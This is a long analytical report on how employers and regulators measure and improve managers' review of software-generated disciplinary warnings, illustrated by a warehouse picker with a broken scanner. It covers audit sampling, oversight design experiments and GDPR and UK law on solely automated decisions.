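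The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies, but only where they do not affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. This rules out planting most warnings about real employees in the live queue. Warnings about invented employees avoid the problem, and would probably go unnoticed in a human resources office that sees only names and minutes. A manager on the warehouse floor would notice at once that nobody of that name works for him.

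A better option is to use closed cases from another warehouse, with the names changed and the evidence that later settled each one included. The manager would know he is being tested and would probably try harder than usual, so the result measures his ability rather than his habits. If he catches 25 of 30 errors in the test but his own approved warnings contain many, he can recognise errors, and the employer should look at his workload and incentives. If he catches 5 of 30, more time alone is unlikely to help.

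### Errors that nobody planted

An employer can avoid false accusations by investigating real decisions after they are made. The EDPS suggests analysing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, that covers different kinds of outcome. The sample has to include approvals, because any errors the manager missed will be among them.

Suppose an auditor investigates all 20 of Manager A's overrides and a random 98 of his 980 approvals, and finds 18 wrong recommendations among the overrides and eight among the approvals. That implies about 80 wrong recommendations across all 980 approvals. The estimated catch rate is therefore 18 out of 98 (18 + 80), or about 18%, which matches the true rate. At 20 minutes a case, the audit takes just under 40 hours. The estimate is still rough, because eight errors in 98 is compatible with an error rate between about 4% and 15%, which puts the catch rate between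 about 11% and 30%. Repeating the audit each month would narrow the range.

When an audit finds no errors, the number of approvals checked determines how much the employer can conclude. If a share *q* of approvals is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. An employer therefore needs to check about 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no errors before it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its approved warnings are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same rule to claims that a task needs no review. Its test of 140 briefs found no errors, which showed only that the error rate was below 2.1%, and even that limit was optimistic because the briefs came from just 20 sets of material. Likewise, 140 correct warnings from one week in which every scanner worked would be weak evidence of the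 error rate in a week when scanners fail.

Audits come too late for the employee, who has already received the warning. The EDPS also notes that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody finds, especially if the system does worse for particular groups. It recommends samples that represent those groups and more scrutiny of risky or uncertain cases. An employer should also calculate *r* and *f* separately for men and women, or for permanent and temporary staff, because a manager who cancels undeserved warnings only for people he likes could still have a respectable average.

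### When nobody agrees who deserved a warning

All of these formulas assume that each warning is either right or wrong. Some warnings are clearly wrong. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives two examples: a warehouse employee flagged for clocking in late on the day of a dentist appointment, and an alert about poor performance linked to the wrong person. An auditor can settle such cases by checking a calendar or a staff number. But whether 40 minutes of slow work after a bereavement deserves a warning depends on what the employer and its staff think is fair, and two conscientious managers may disagree.

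The practical answer is to measure the two separately. An employer can count a recommendation as wrong only if it rests on a false fact or breaks a written rule, and calculate *e*, *r* and *f* on that basis. This definition leaves out harsh but accurate warnings, so a manager who is good at spotting broken scanners could score well while approving a policy that most staff consider unjust.

For the remaining cases, two people can decide independently with all the evidence. The EDPS recommends more than one independent reviewer for decisions with serious effects, such as disciplinary proceedings, and wants organisations to document how often reviewers agree. If they often disagree, the employer's standard is vague, and it would be misleading to treat one reviewer's decision as correct and mark the manager against it.

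Even a fairly reliable panel can make a good manager look bad. Suppose a panel investigates all 1,000 warnings and classifies 95% of them correctly. It recognises 95 of the 100 wrong ones, but also labels 45 of the 900 right ones as wrong. A perfect manager, who rejected the 100 wrong warnings and no others, would appear to have caught 95 errors out of 140, a catch rate of 68%. The rarer real errors are, the more the panel's mistakes distort the measured rate.

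Predictions raise a different difficulty. If software predicts that an employee will resign within six months, the employer can eventually check whether the prediction was right, but only if nobody acted on it. A manager who gives her a pay rise may have prevented the resignation, and one who stops giving her interesting work may have caused it.

### Indicators that become targets

Managers who know how head office measures them can improve the number without improving the review. If head office expects them to override 10% of recommendations, Manager A fails despite careful review, and Manager B passes by choosing at random. A minimum time per case encourages people to leave files open, and a target for few reversals encourages them to talk employees out of appealing. Seeded errors are harder to game, but managers who review together will soon learn to spot them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*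 advises treating such test sets as sensitive and changing them regularly.

Recording overrides can also frighten managers into approving more. In Poland, a handbook for public employment services told staff that the system recorded any change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct the software's profiles of job seekers because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, staff feared punishment and so rarely went against the algorithm.

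An employer can reduce both problems by using the measures to judge the arrangement rather than the manager. If managers across a warehouse catch 20% of seeded errors, the employer has reason to check whether they can see the fault log. Thirty seeded errors are also too few to justify punishing or rewarding one manager. The EDPS similarly wants failures to lead to an analysis of their causes and not to scapegoating. But the employer cannot ignore individuals altogether, and has to speak to a manager who approves 1,000 warnings in a single sitting.

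### What regulators propose and what employers publish

Regulators increasingly ask for evidence about reviewers as well as software. The EDPS proposes the most detailed measures, including error detection rates, override frequency, reaction times and periodic tests in which people decide without the system. Its list is voluntary for EU institutions and does not bind private employers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its guidelines after a consultation, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Neither the EDPS list nor the Dutch consultation document sets a minimum error detection rate, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* deliberately leaves its thresholds to each organisation.

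Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They found no shared measures of accountability, and concluded that research on governance does not measure oversight or redress. Their review did not focus on employment, but an employer would not find an accepted benchmark in that literature.

No employer appears to publish a catch rate for its managers. The available figures on checking are mostly self-reported. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a UK government survey in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. An organisation that gives its manager 40 seconds a case could truthfully say that it checks outputs. The ICO has also found that many employers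 that automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

Public bodies disclose somewhat more. British central government departments have to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and the register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, the ICO reports. The register shows which tools exist but not how often the staff who use them catch errors. The 95% figure for VioGén came from an external audit, and it measures agreement rather than how often staff catch errors.

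The EDPS asks organisations to report their oversight measures to management, not to the public, but its earlier report includes a proposal from the researcher Laux that institutions share the results of tests of human oversight. Employers have a reason to resist this. To calculate a catch rate, a company has to count the wrong warnings that its managers approved, and a dismissed employee's lawyer could use that number against it.

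## What makes managers examine a recommendation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most attempts to stop people accepting wrong AI output into two groups. Some make people weigh the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is. An employer that discovers its managers catch only a fifth of wrong warnings could try either approach. It could also change the job itself, including how much time managers have, whom they talk to and what consequences they face for overriding a recommendation. Researchers have mostly tested screens and instructions, probably because those are easier to vary in a laboratory.

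### Judging before the recommendation appears

If managers have to record their own decision before they see the software's, they have to look at the facts to reach one. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing design, meaning one that interrupts quick acceptance.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a test in which 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probable guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in the third case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But in the two cases where the AI was right, only 35% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63% of those who judged afterwards.

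Most of the gain disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43% of them ended up with the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference could easily be chance. So recording a judgement first is not enough to stop people from abandoning it. An employer also needs a rule for when a manager disagrees with the recommendation, for example that his first decision stands unless he can name the fact that changed his mind.

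The wider evidence on forcing designs is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, with a larger benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also makes people accept fewer correct suggestions, which matters when most recommendations are right. If 10% of warnings are wrong and the design makes a manager reject two percentage points more of the correct ones, he has to reject over 18 points more of the wrong ones before he makes fewer mistakes overall. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.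 According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

### Warnings about errors and about responsibility

A simpler remedy is to tell managers that the software makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both on 93 people, 90% of them full-time students. Each participant played a recruiter and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

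One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking the dashboard's assessment was essential. A third group read that data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| Group | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct picks out of 5, first job | Correct picks out of 5, second job | Rating of own decisions, out of 5 |
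|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more, but they did not choose measurably better applicants. The extra checking may still have helped, because across all the groups, people who opened more detail pages chose better applicants. The task was also too easy to show much improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct picks out of five. People who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than those with basic instructions. If an employer asked its managers whether a warning had helped, they would say that it had, even if they caught no more errors.

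The notice of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in experiments already expect somebody to evaluate them. They also cite research in which people decided better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. Telling a manager that he is responsible for the picker's warning doesn't inform him about her scanner, but he at least has a reason to check the facts if he knows that somebody will ask which ones he checked.

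Experiencing a system's errors may teach managers to examine its recommendations better than instructions do. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of industrial process control in which people who encountered the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. They propose putting deliberate errors into the software and pointing out the ones that users miss, as airport security does with fictional threats in scanner images. Training also has to cover the particular errors the software tends to make. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which about 60% of participants failed to notice that a hiring algorithm was biased, even when the researchers prompted them to look. It recommends teaching recruiters how such tools usually fail and testing the tools with mismatched résumés before use.

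### Explanations, confidence figures and finer detail

Many vendors offer explanations as a way to stop managers from approving recommendations without examining them. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Participants judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a job, with advice that was right 75% of the time. In three of the experiments, some participants also saw an explanation, either a heatmap that darkened the words the software rated as important or a chart of how far the applicant met each criterion.

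In those three experiments, people without advice were right 71% to 73% of the time, while people who received wrong advice were right 61% to 63% of the time. Explanations did not reduce this drop, and they raised overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. A heatmap shows which words influenced the software but not whether the software drew the right conclusion from them. For the picker with the broken scanner, "40 minutes without a scan, limit 30" explains the flag completely and accurately but gives her manager no reason to doubt it.

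Showing people how the parts of a recommendation fit together can increase unwarranted trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. By design, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Seeing agreement led people to follow the AI more, including when it was wrong, while seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

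Agreement could mislead the picker's manager in the same way, since her idle time and her low rate both come from the broken scanner.

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong output only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the task. This fits the earlier model of a manager's incentives, in which putting the fault log on the screen cut the time for a check from 20 minutes to five. A useful explanation of the flag would therefore link to the maintenance record for that scanner, because a list of the software's reasons would leave the manager with the whole investigation to do.

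Confidence figures can mislead for a similar reason. The software may report with 98% confidence that nobody scanned anything for 40 minutes, and be correct, but have no data on the reason. The figure would then apply to the gap in scanning, not to whether a warning is justified. It would be more useful to tell the manager how often earlier flags of this kind turned out to be wrong, which the employer can only work out if it has investigated some of them.

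Splitting a score into parts does not seem to help much either. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, half of the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For the first job, those with three ratings spent 181 seconds on the opening page, compared with 106 seconds for the others, but they did no more checking elsewhere and chose no better. Kupfer and colleagues still advise against single scores, though this result gives that advice little support. There may be good reasons to show managers three ratings instead of one, but all three would still come from the software's own data.

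### A second reviewer

A second person helps most when they judge independently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 decisions from existing studies, including skin cancer diagnoses and rearrest predictions, the tree was more accurate in all ten datasets than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The overall gain was 4.45 percentage points, and the tree needed the second person in about 20% to 49% of cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds that it also takes 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote among people.

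However, the tree was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time. People who got advice directly from the AI kept their own correct judgement 80% of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who got its advice rejected it too often when it was right.

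A warehouse operator might not want that trade-off. Suppose the differences that Berger and colleagues measured also applied to 1,000 proposed warnings, of which 100 are undeserved. The tree would handle about 94 more of the deserved warnings correctly, but let through about 12 more of the undeserved ones. An employer would prefer the tree only if it thought an undeserved warning was less than about eight times as bad as a dropped deserved one. It could instead require both people to agree before a warning goes out, which would stop more undeserved warnings but also drop more deserved ones.

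A second reviewer who reads the first one's template adds little. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Each reviewer may also check less carefully, expecting the other to do it.

### Time, a hearing and a safe override

A cap on cases per reviewer gives reviewers time to check each one. A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs 20 minutes a case can handle 18, so the roughly 36 notices a day at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse would require two reviewers. Cases above the cap have to wait or lapse. If they took effect at a deadline without review, the cap would only move some employees from a hurried review to none.

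Simpler ways to slow people down are less promising. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists extra clicks and disclaimers at the point of decision. These may interrupt a careless approval, but a manager with 200 flags to review will probably get used to clicking through without examining each recommendation.

Hearing the employee gives the manager evidence that no redesign of the screen can supply. Amazon's guidance already includes a conversation, but only after the software has flagged the case, so the picker has to argue against a finding. A manager who asks "What happened after two o'clock?" is more likely to hear about the scanner than one who asks whether she has an excuse. Experiments on this are scarce, though data from real recruiters offer some support. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, the software's own lists scored at most 0.699 on a measure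 of gender fairness, lists that recruiters had reviewed scored 0.791, and candidates that recruiters found themselves scored 0.813. The recruiters improved the software's lists, but did slightly better when they gathered their own evidence. A hearing takes perhaps ten minutes and favours people who explain themselves well, so the manager also has to check what he hears.

None of this helps if an override damages the manager's prospects, as it did in the experiment by Kremer and colleagues. One remedy is to hide the software's recommendation from whoever appraises the manager, so that they cannot punish the manager for ignoring it. Another is to protect managers who cite a true and relevant fact for an override, even if the picker turns out to be a poor worker. Protecting every override would go too far, because the recruiters who most often overruled their hiring test hired people who left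 sooner.

### Who checks what

No single manager can use all these remedies at once, so the work has to be divided. Gaube and colleagues show one way to divide it in a hypothetical hiring system. Applicants record answers to interview questions, and software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The software makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, and even more when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the score.

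| Layer of oversight | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors and accents in one applicant's recording | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Scores and error rates across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment | Stop the software and propose a remedy |

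Each layer has information that the others lack. The manager can listen to the recording, and the technician can see that a whole group of applicants scores too low. The warning about poor sound is more useful to the manager than a general confidence figure, because he learns what may have gone wrong and can check by listening to the recording.

The example is a plan on paper, so it does not show how many errors such a team would catch. Completing it did reveal that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues also warn that people who mostly oversee software may lose the expertise they need to judge it, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance.

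Checking recommendations also has to be bearable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading students in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer, and found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired. Afterwards, all four groups thought it more realistic to check a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks.

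The participants wanted to know their role, how the AI reached its decisions and where it was weak. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other people doing the same work. Faas and colleagues turned this into twelve points for designers to consider. One participant, who looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, had a better experience than others in the group. A manager may likewise take more care when asked to find undeserved warnings than when asked to clear the queue.

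One of their ideas, leaving out the button for accepting each grade, would be dangerous in a disciplinary system. Two groups did this so that reviewers would not feel obliged to redo every grade. In a warehouse, warnings would then no longer need approval and would take effect unless somebody objected, even if nobody had read them. The workshops also collected reviewers' preferences but did not test whether the designs helped them find errors.

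### The warehouse flag, redesigned

These findings suggest a different path for the picker's 40 minutes.

| Step | As the flag works now | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| The scans stop | The software counts the minutes | The software also checks the scanner, conveyor and maintenance logs, and closes the case if they explain the gap |
| The manager gets a message | Idle minutes that count towards a warning | The time and place of the gap, with no proposed penalty |
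| He talks to the picker | He asks whether she has an excuse | He asks what happened, and checks at least one fact outside the scan data |
| He decides | He fills in a template about the idle time | He records his decision and the fact, and only then sees the software's proposal |
| He and the software disagree | He has to justify the override | A second person decides from the evidence, without knowing who proposed what |
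| The deadline passes | The warning is late | The flag lapses |

The change to the conversation matters most. Until then, everything the manager knows comes from data the software also had. Suppose the picker's scanner had a flat battery and she replaced it herself, so the fault never reached the maintenance log. The software cannot detect this, but the manager can find out by asking her and then the colleague who lent her the battery. If she had been on her phone, he would probably get a different answer. His decision now depends on what happened, which is what control requires. The other changes keep the software from influencing him before he has asked, or keep his answer from being lost afterwards.

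The employer still has to decide what happens when nobody can confirm or contradict the picker's story. For a first warning, it could reasonably give her the benefit of the doubt.

Under the incentive model, checking the logs automatically can discourage managers from checking warnings themselves. If the automatic checks removed 60 of the 100 wrong warnings among 1,000, the manager would spend 940 minutes checking for each error he caught, up from 400, and he might stop. The employer therefore has to require the conversation, because it will seem less necessary as the data improve.

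### Checking a sample well

Nobody has shown that this design, or most of its parts, would work for months in a real warehouse. Participants in the experiments judged three criminal cases, 16 résumés or two lists of applicants, usually without knowing the people or having other work to do. A warning about errors might affect a busy manager more than it would a student, or the manager might stop noticing it within a week. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating such warnings regularly, because automation bias grows when a system runs for a long time without errors, but they did not test repetition.

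Cost is the harder obstacle to overcome. Firms adopt the software partly to save the time that checking takes, and checking 1,000 warnings for 20 minutes each takes up about two full-time salaries. An employer that wants to keep the savings will be drawn to remedies that take almost no time, such as a notice of responsibility, an explanation or an extra click, but these have some of the weakest evidence behind them.

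An employer could have reviewers check fewer warnings thoroughly instead of checking all of them briefly. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a month for 1,000 warnings, 100 of which are wrong. If he checks them all, he has less than two and a half minutes for each, enough to reread the screen and perhaps catch five errors. If he spends 20 minutes on each of 120 randomly chosen warnings, he will see about 12 errors and catch six. That is only one more, but he also learns why those six warnings were wrong. If four involved broken scanners, the employer can change the rule for everybody.

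A manager catches more errors if he chooses cases that look odd, such as a long gap in the work of somebody who hardly ever stops. If 40% of those are wrong, he finds 24 errors in 120 checks. Some of the sample should still be random, because otherwise he will find only the kinds of error he already suspects.

Sampling suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as proposed shifts. If an employer sampled warnings, the other 880 employees would be disciplined based on flags nobody had examined. An employer that can do only 120 proper checks a month can avoid this by issuing no more than 120 warnings and dropping the other flags. Some people who deserved a warning would not get one that month, but anyone who regularly stops work for 40 minutes will soon be flagged again.

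## When the law counts an approval as a human decision

An employer that properly checks only some of its warnings needs to know how the law treats the rest. In the EU and the UK, employees have stronger rights against a decision that software takes alone than against one that a manager takes with its help. Suppose two warehouses use the same software and issue the same warnings, including the same wrong ones. The software sends them by itself in the first warehouse, while a manager approves each one within seconds in the second. If that approval counted as a human decision, only employees in the first warehouse could insist on an explanation and a review, and any employer could avoid these duties by having someone approve warnings without checking them.

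Lawmakers, regulators and courts have therefore had to define when a person's involvement is real. Their tests are easiest to compare when applied to one case. The picker's scanner breaks, and her manager receives a flag showing 40 idle minutes and a proposed written warning. He has the authority to reject the warning. He reads the flag, does not speak to her or look for a fault log, and approves the warning after 40 seconds. None of the laws below applies in New York, where the Staten Island warehouse is, so suppose the same thing happens in Rotterdam in the Netherlands, Coventry in England and San Bernardino in California.

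### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, describes this as a prohibition, so it protects employees even if they have never heard of it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the employee obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

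Employers would struggle to use these exceptions for disciplinary warnings. Employees can rarely refuse consent freely, and managers issued warnings for generations without software, so it is hard to argue that automation is necessary.

A dismissal clearly has a significant effect, but a first written warning may not, because it changes neither the picker's pay nor her hours. But it counts towards the next warning, and under the Staten Island rule that Reuters described, six write-ups in a year lead to dismissal. A court that considered only the latest warning would ignore how the software's earlier findings add up. It seems reasonable to assume that the picker's warning is significant, at least if she already has several.

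Most disputes are then about the word "solely". The EU's data protection regulators rejected a literal reading, under which a single click by a manager would take a warning outside Article 22. Under their joint guidelines, revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. According to the ICO's 2019 summary of the guidelines, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, must weigh it up and interpret it, and need the authority and competence to go against it. Under the guidelines, they should also consider all the relevant data.

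The picker's manager had the authority, and perhaps the competence, but he did not weigh anything up and ignored the two most relevant pieces of evidence, her account and the fault log. Under the guidelines, her warning is a solely automated decision. An employer could fairly object that one hasty approval does not show a routine, but a log with hundreds of 40-second approvals would show one. The guidelines do not bind courts, although judges often rely on them.

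### SCHUFA and the score that decides

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case about a refused loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it just supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

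The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA could have refused to give the applicant an explanation on the grounds that it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have explained a formula it had never seen.

Like the lender, many employers buy a score from a vendor without knowing the formula, and they ask a manager to act on the result. If the manager draws strongly on the score, his approval no longer protects the employer, because the decision came before the approval. The case concerned two separate companies, so a court would have to extend the ruling to a firm that runs its own software. The extension would be small, since the Court was concerned with the score's actual effect on the applicant. The picker's manager used only the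 flag, so it is hard to see how he could have drawn on it more strongly.

The Court did not define "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, which suggests measuring how often managers approve the software's recommendations. Like the override rate, that would be a poor test by itself. A manager who investigates every warning the software recommends may approve nearly all of them and still draw on his own findings, if he uses the software only to choose which cases to examine. To prove this, an employer needs a record of what the manager found.

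### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case against Uber, which had human reviewers. Uber had told drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023* (2023), notes that there was no personal contact and that the drivers lost a significant amount of income. The drivers asked for the information that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to automated decisions. Uber replied that its employees had investigated the signs of fraud before it deactivated anyone, and a lower court accepted this.

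On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers before the decision, so the court regarded the human involvement as little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to tell the drivers how it had reached the decisions. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold relevant information. The drivers' union later reported the penalties for not obeying that order in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

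People often confuse this 2023 ruling with one from 2021. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that a lower court in the same city treated some dismissals as solely automated and gave Uber a week to restore the drivers' accounts. That was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not appear, so the court did not test Uber's claims about its reviewers. The court in the 2023 case did test those claims, but it gave the drivers a right to information and did not restore their accounts.

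The picker's employer would also have to prove that the manager's review was more than symbolic. It could show that he was experienced and had the power to cancel the warning, which is more than Uber showed. But it could not show that he had heard her side, and the software's log would show that he spent 40 seconds on the review. He worked in the same building as the picker, so the employer could hardly argue that asking her was impractical.

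### Proposed changes to Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. One change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. An employer could then automate warnings that its managers used to issue, without explaining why they could not keep issuing them.

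The change has met resistance among the member states. The Council, which represents their governments, began discussing the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026) in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The half of the package that concerns the AI Act reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, but by June the GDPR half was on a different course, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Article 22 still applies in its present form unless the EU amends it.

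Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027. In Spain, a company told the data protection authority, the AEPD, that it was considering software to score and rank CVs, and that a person would always make the final decision. The AEPD responded with a formal warning, which is a preventive measure and not a penalty. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* explains that the person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the software has not predetermined. The picker's manager could have done this but did not, so a promise that he had the final say would not have reassured the AEPD.

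### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The new articles and the parallel rules for the police in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That is similar to the EU regulators' position, but the consequences are milder, because UK employers may now take most significant decisions by software alone. The stricter rules mainly concern sensitive data, such as health records or trade union membership, so they would apply to an employer that fed sickness records into its warning system. For other automated decisions, the employer must tell the employee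 about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act does not define meaningful involvement. It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person, for example of their performance at work. A minister can also make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to exclude reviews under a certain length, or to declare that a manager's signature on a warning is enough.

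The Act's test for the intelligence services is weak, because it counts a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, the picker's warning would be a human decision even if the manager had never opened the message, as long as he could have. Amazon made a similar defence in the Baltimore case, arguing that supervisors could override the system.

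#### Employers who thought a person had decided

The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, published in March, mainly found that many are probably relying on solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them. More careful employers may have been more willing to volunteer, in which case the problem is probably worse elsewhere.

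Most of these employers believed that their software only supported decisions. They usually required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the evidence suggested that managers often ignored the answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. He was trained to review everyone, but he studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

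A single manager can make human decisions about some employees and rubber-stamp automated decisions about others. The manager described earlier investigates the 100 warnings that surprise him and spends 10 seconds on each of the other 900. Unless he can show that 10 seconds was enough to assess each of the 900, the law could treat the decisions about those employees as automated.

The ICO lets employers choose between involving a person meaningfully in each decision and admitting that the decision is automated. The second option isn't always worse for employees. In the last section's example, a hurried reviewer caught perhaps five of 100 wrong warnings. Suppose the employer instead let the software issue all the warnings and gave employees a proper right to contest them, and half of the challenges to wrong warnings succeeded. If more than ten of the 100 wrongly warned employees complained,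 their challenges would correct more errors than the reviewer did. The picker would probably complain, because she knows that her scanner broke. But the warning would already be on her record, and an employee who feared annoying her manager might not contest it.

MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations.

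#### The draft guidance

On the day it published the report, the ICO also opened a consultation on new guidance. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five things that a reviewer should do or have. Applied to the picker's manager, they give this result:

| What the draft guidance expects | The manager who took 40 seconds |
|---|---|
| Assesses the decision early enough to affect it | He saw it in time but did not assess it |
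| Can influence the outcome | Yes |
| Has the discretion and authority to alter it | Yes, unless human resources would reverse him |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Doubtful, if nobody has told him that broken scanners cause flags |
| Takes account of the relevant data and factors | No |

The warning would be solely automated, and the picker would have the four safeguards. The expectation about training is stricter than the earlier conditions for control in one respect, since a manager can recognise a wrong warning without understanding the software's logic. It is looser in another, because it covers understanding the employee's case only as part of the relevant data. A penalty for overriding could count against the employer too. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the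 ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, and thought that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had assessed the decisions.

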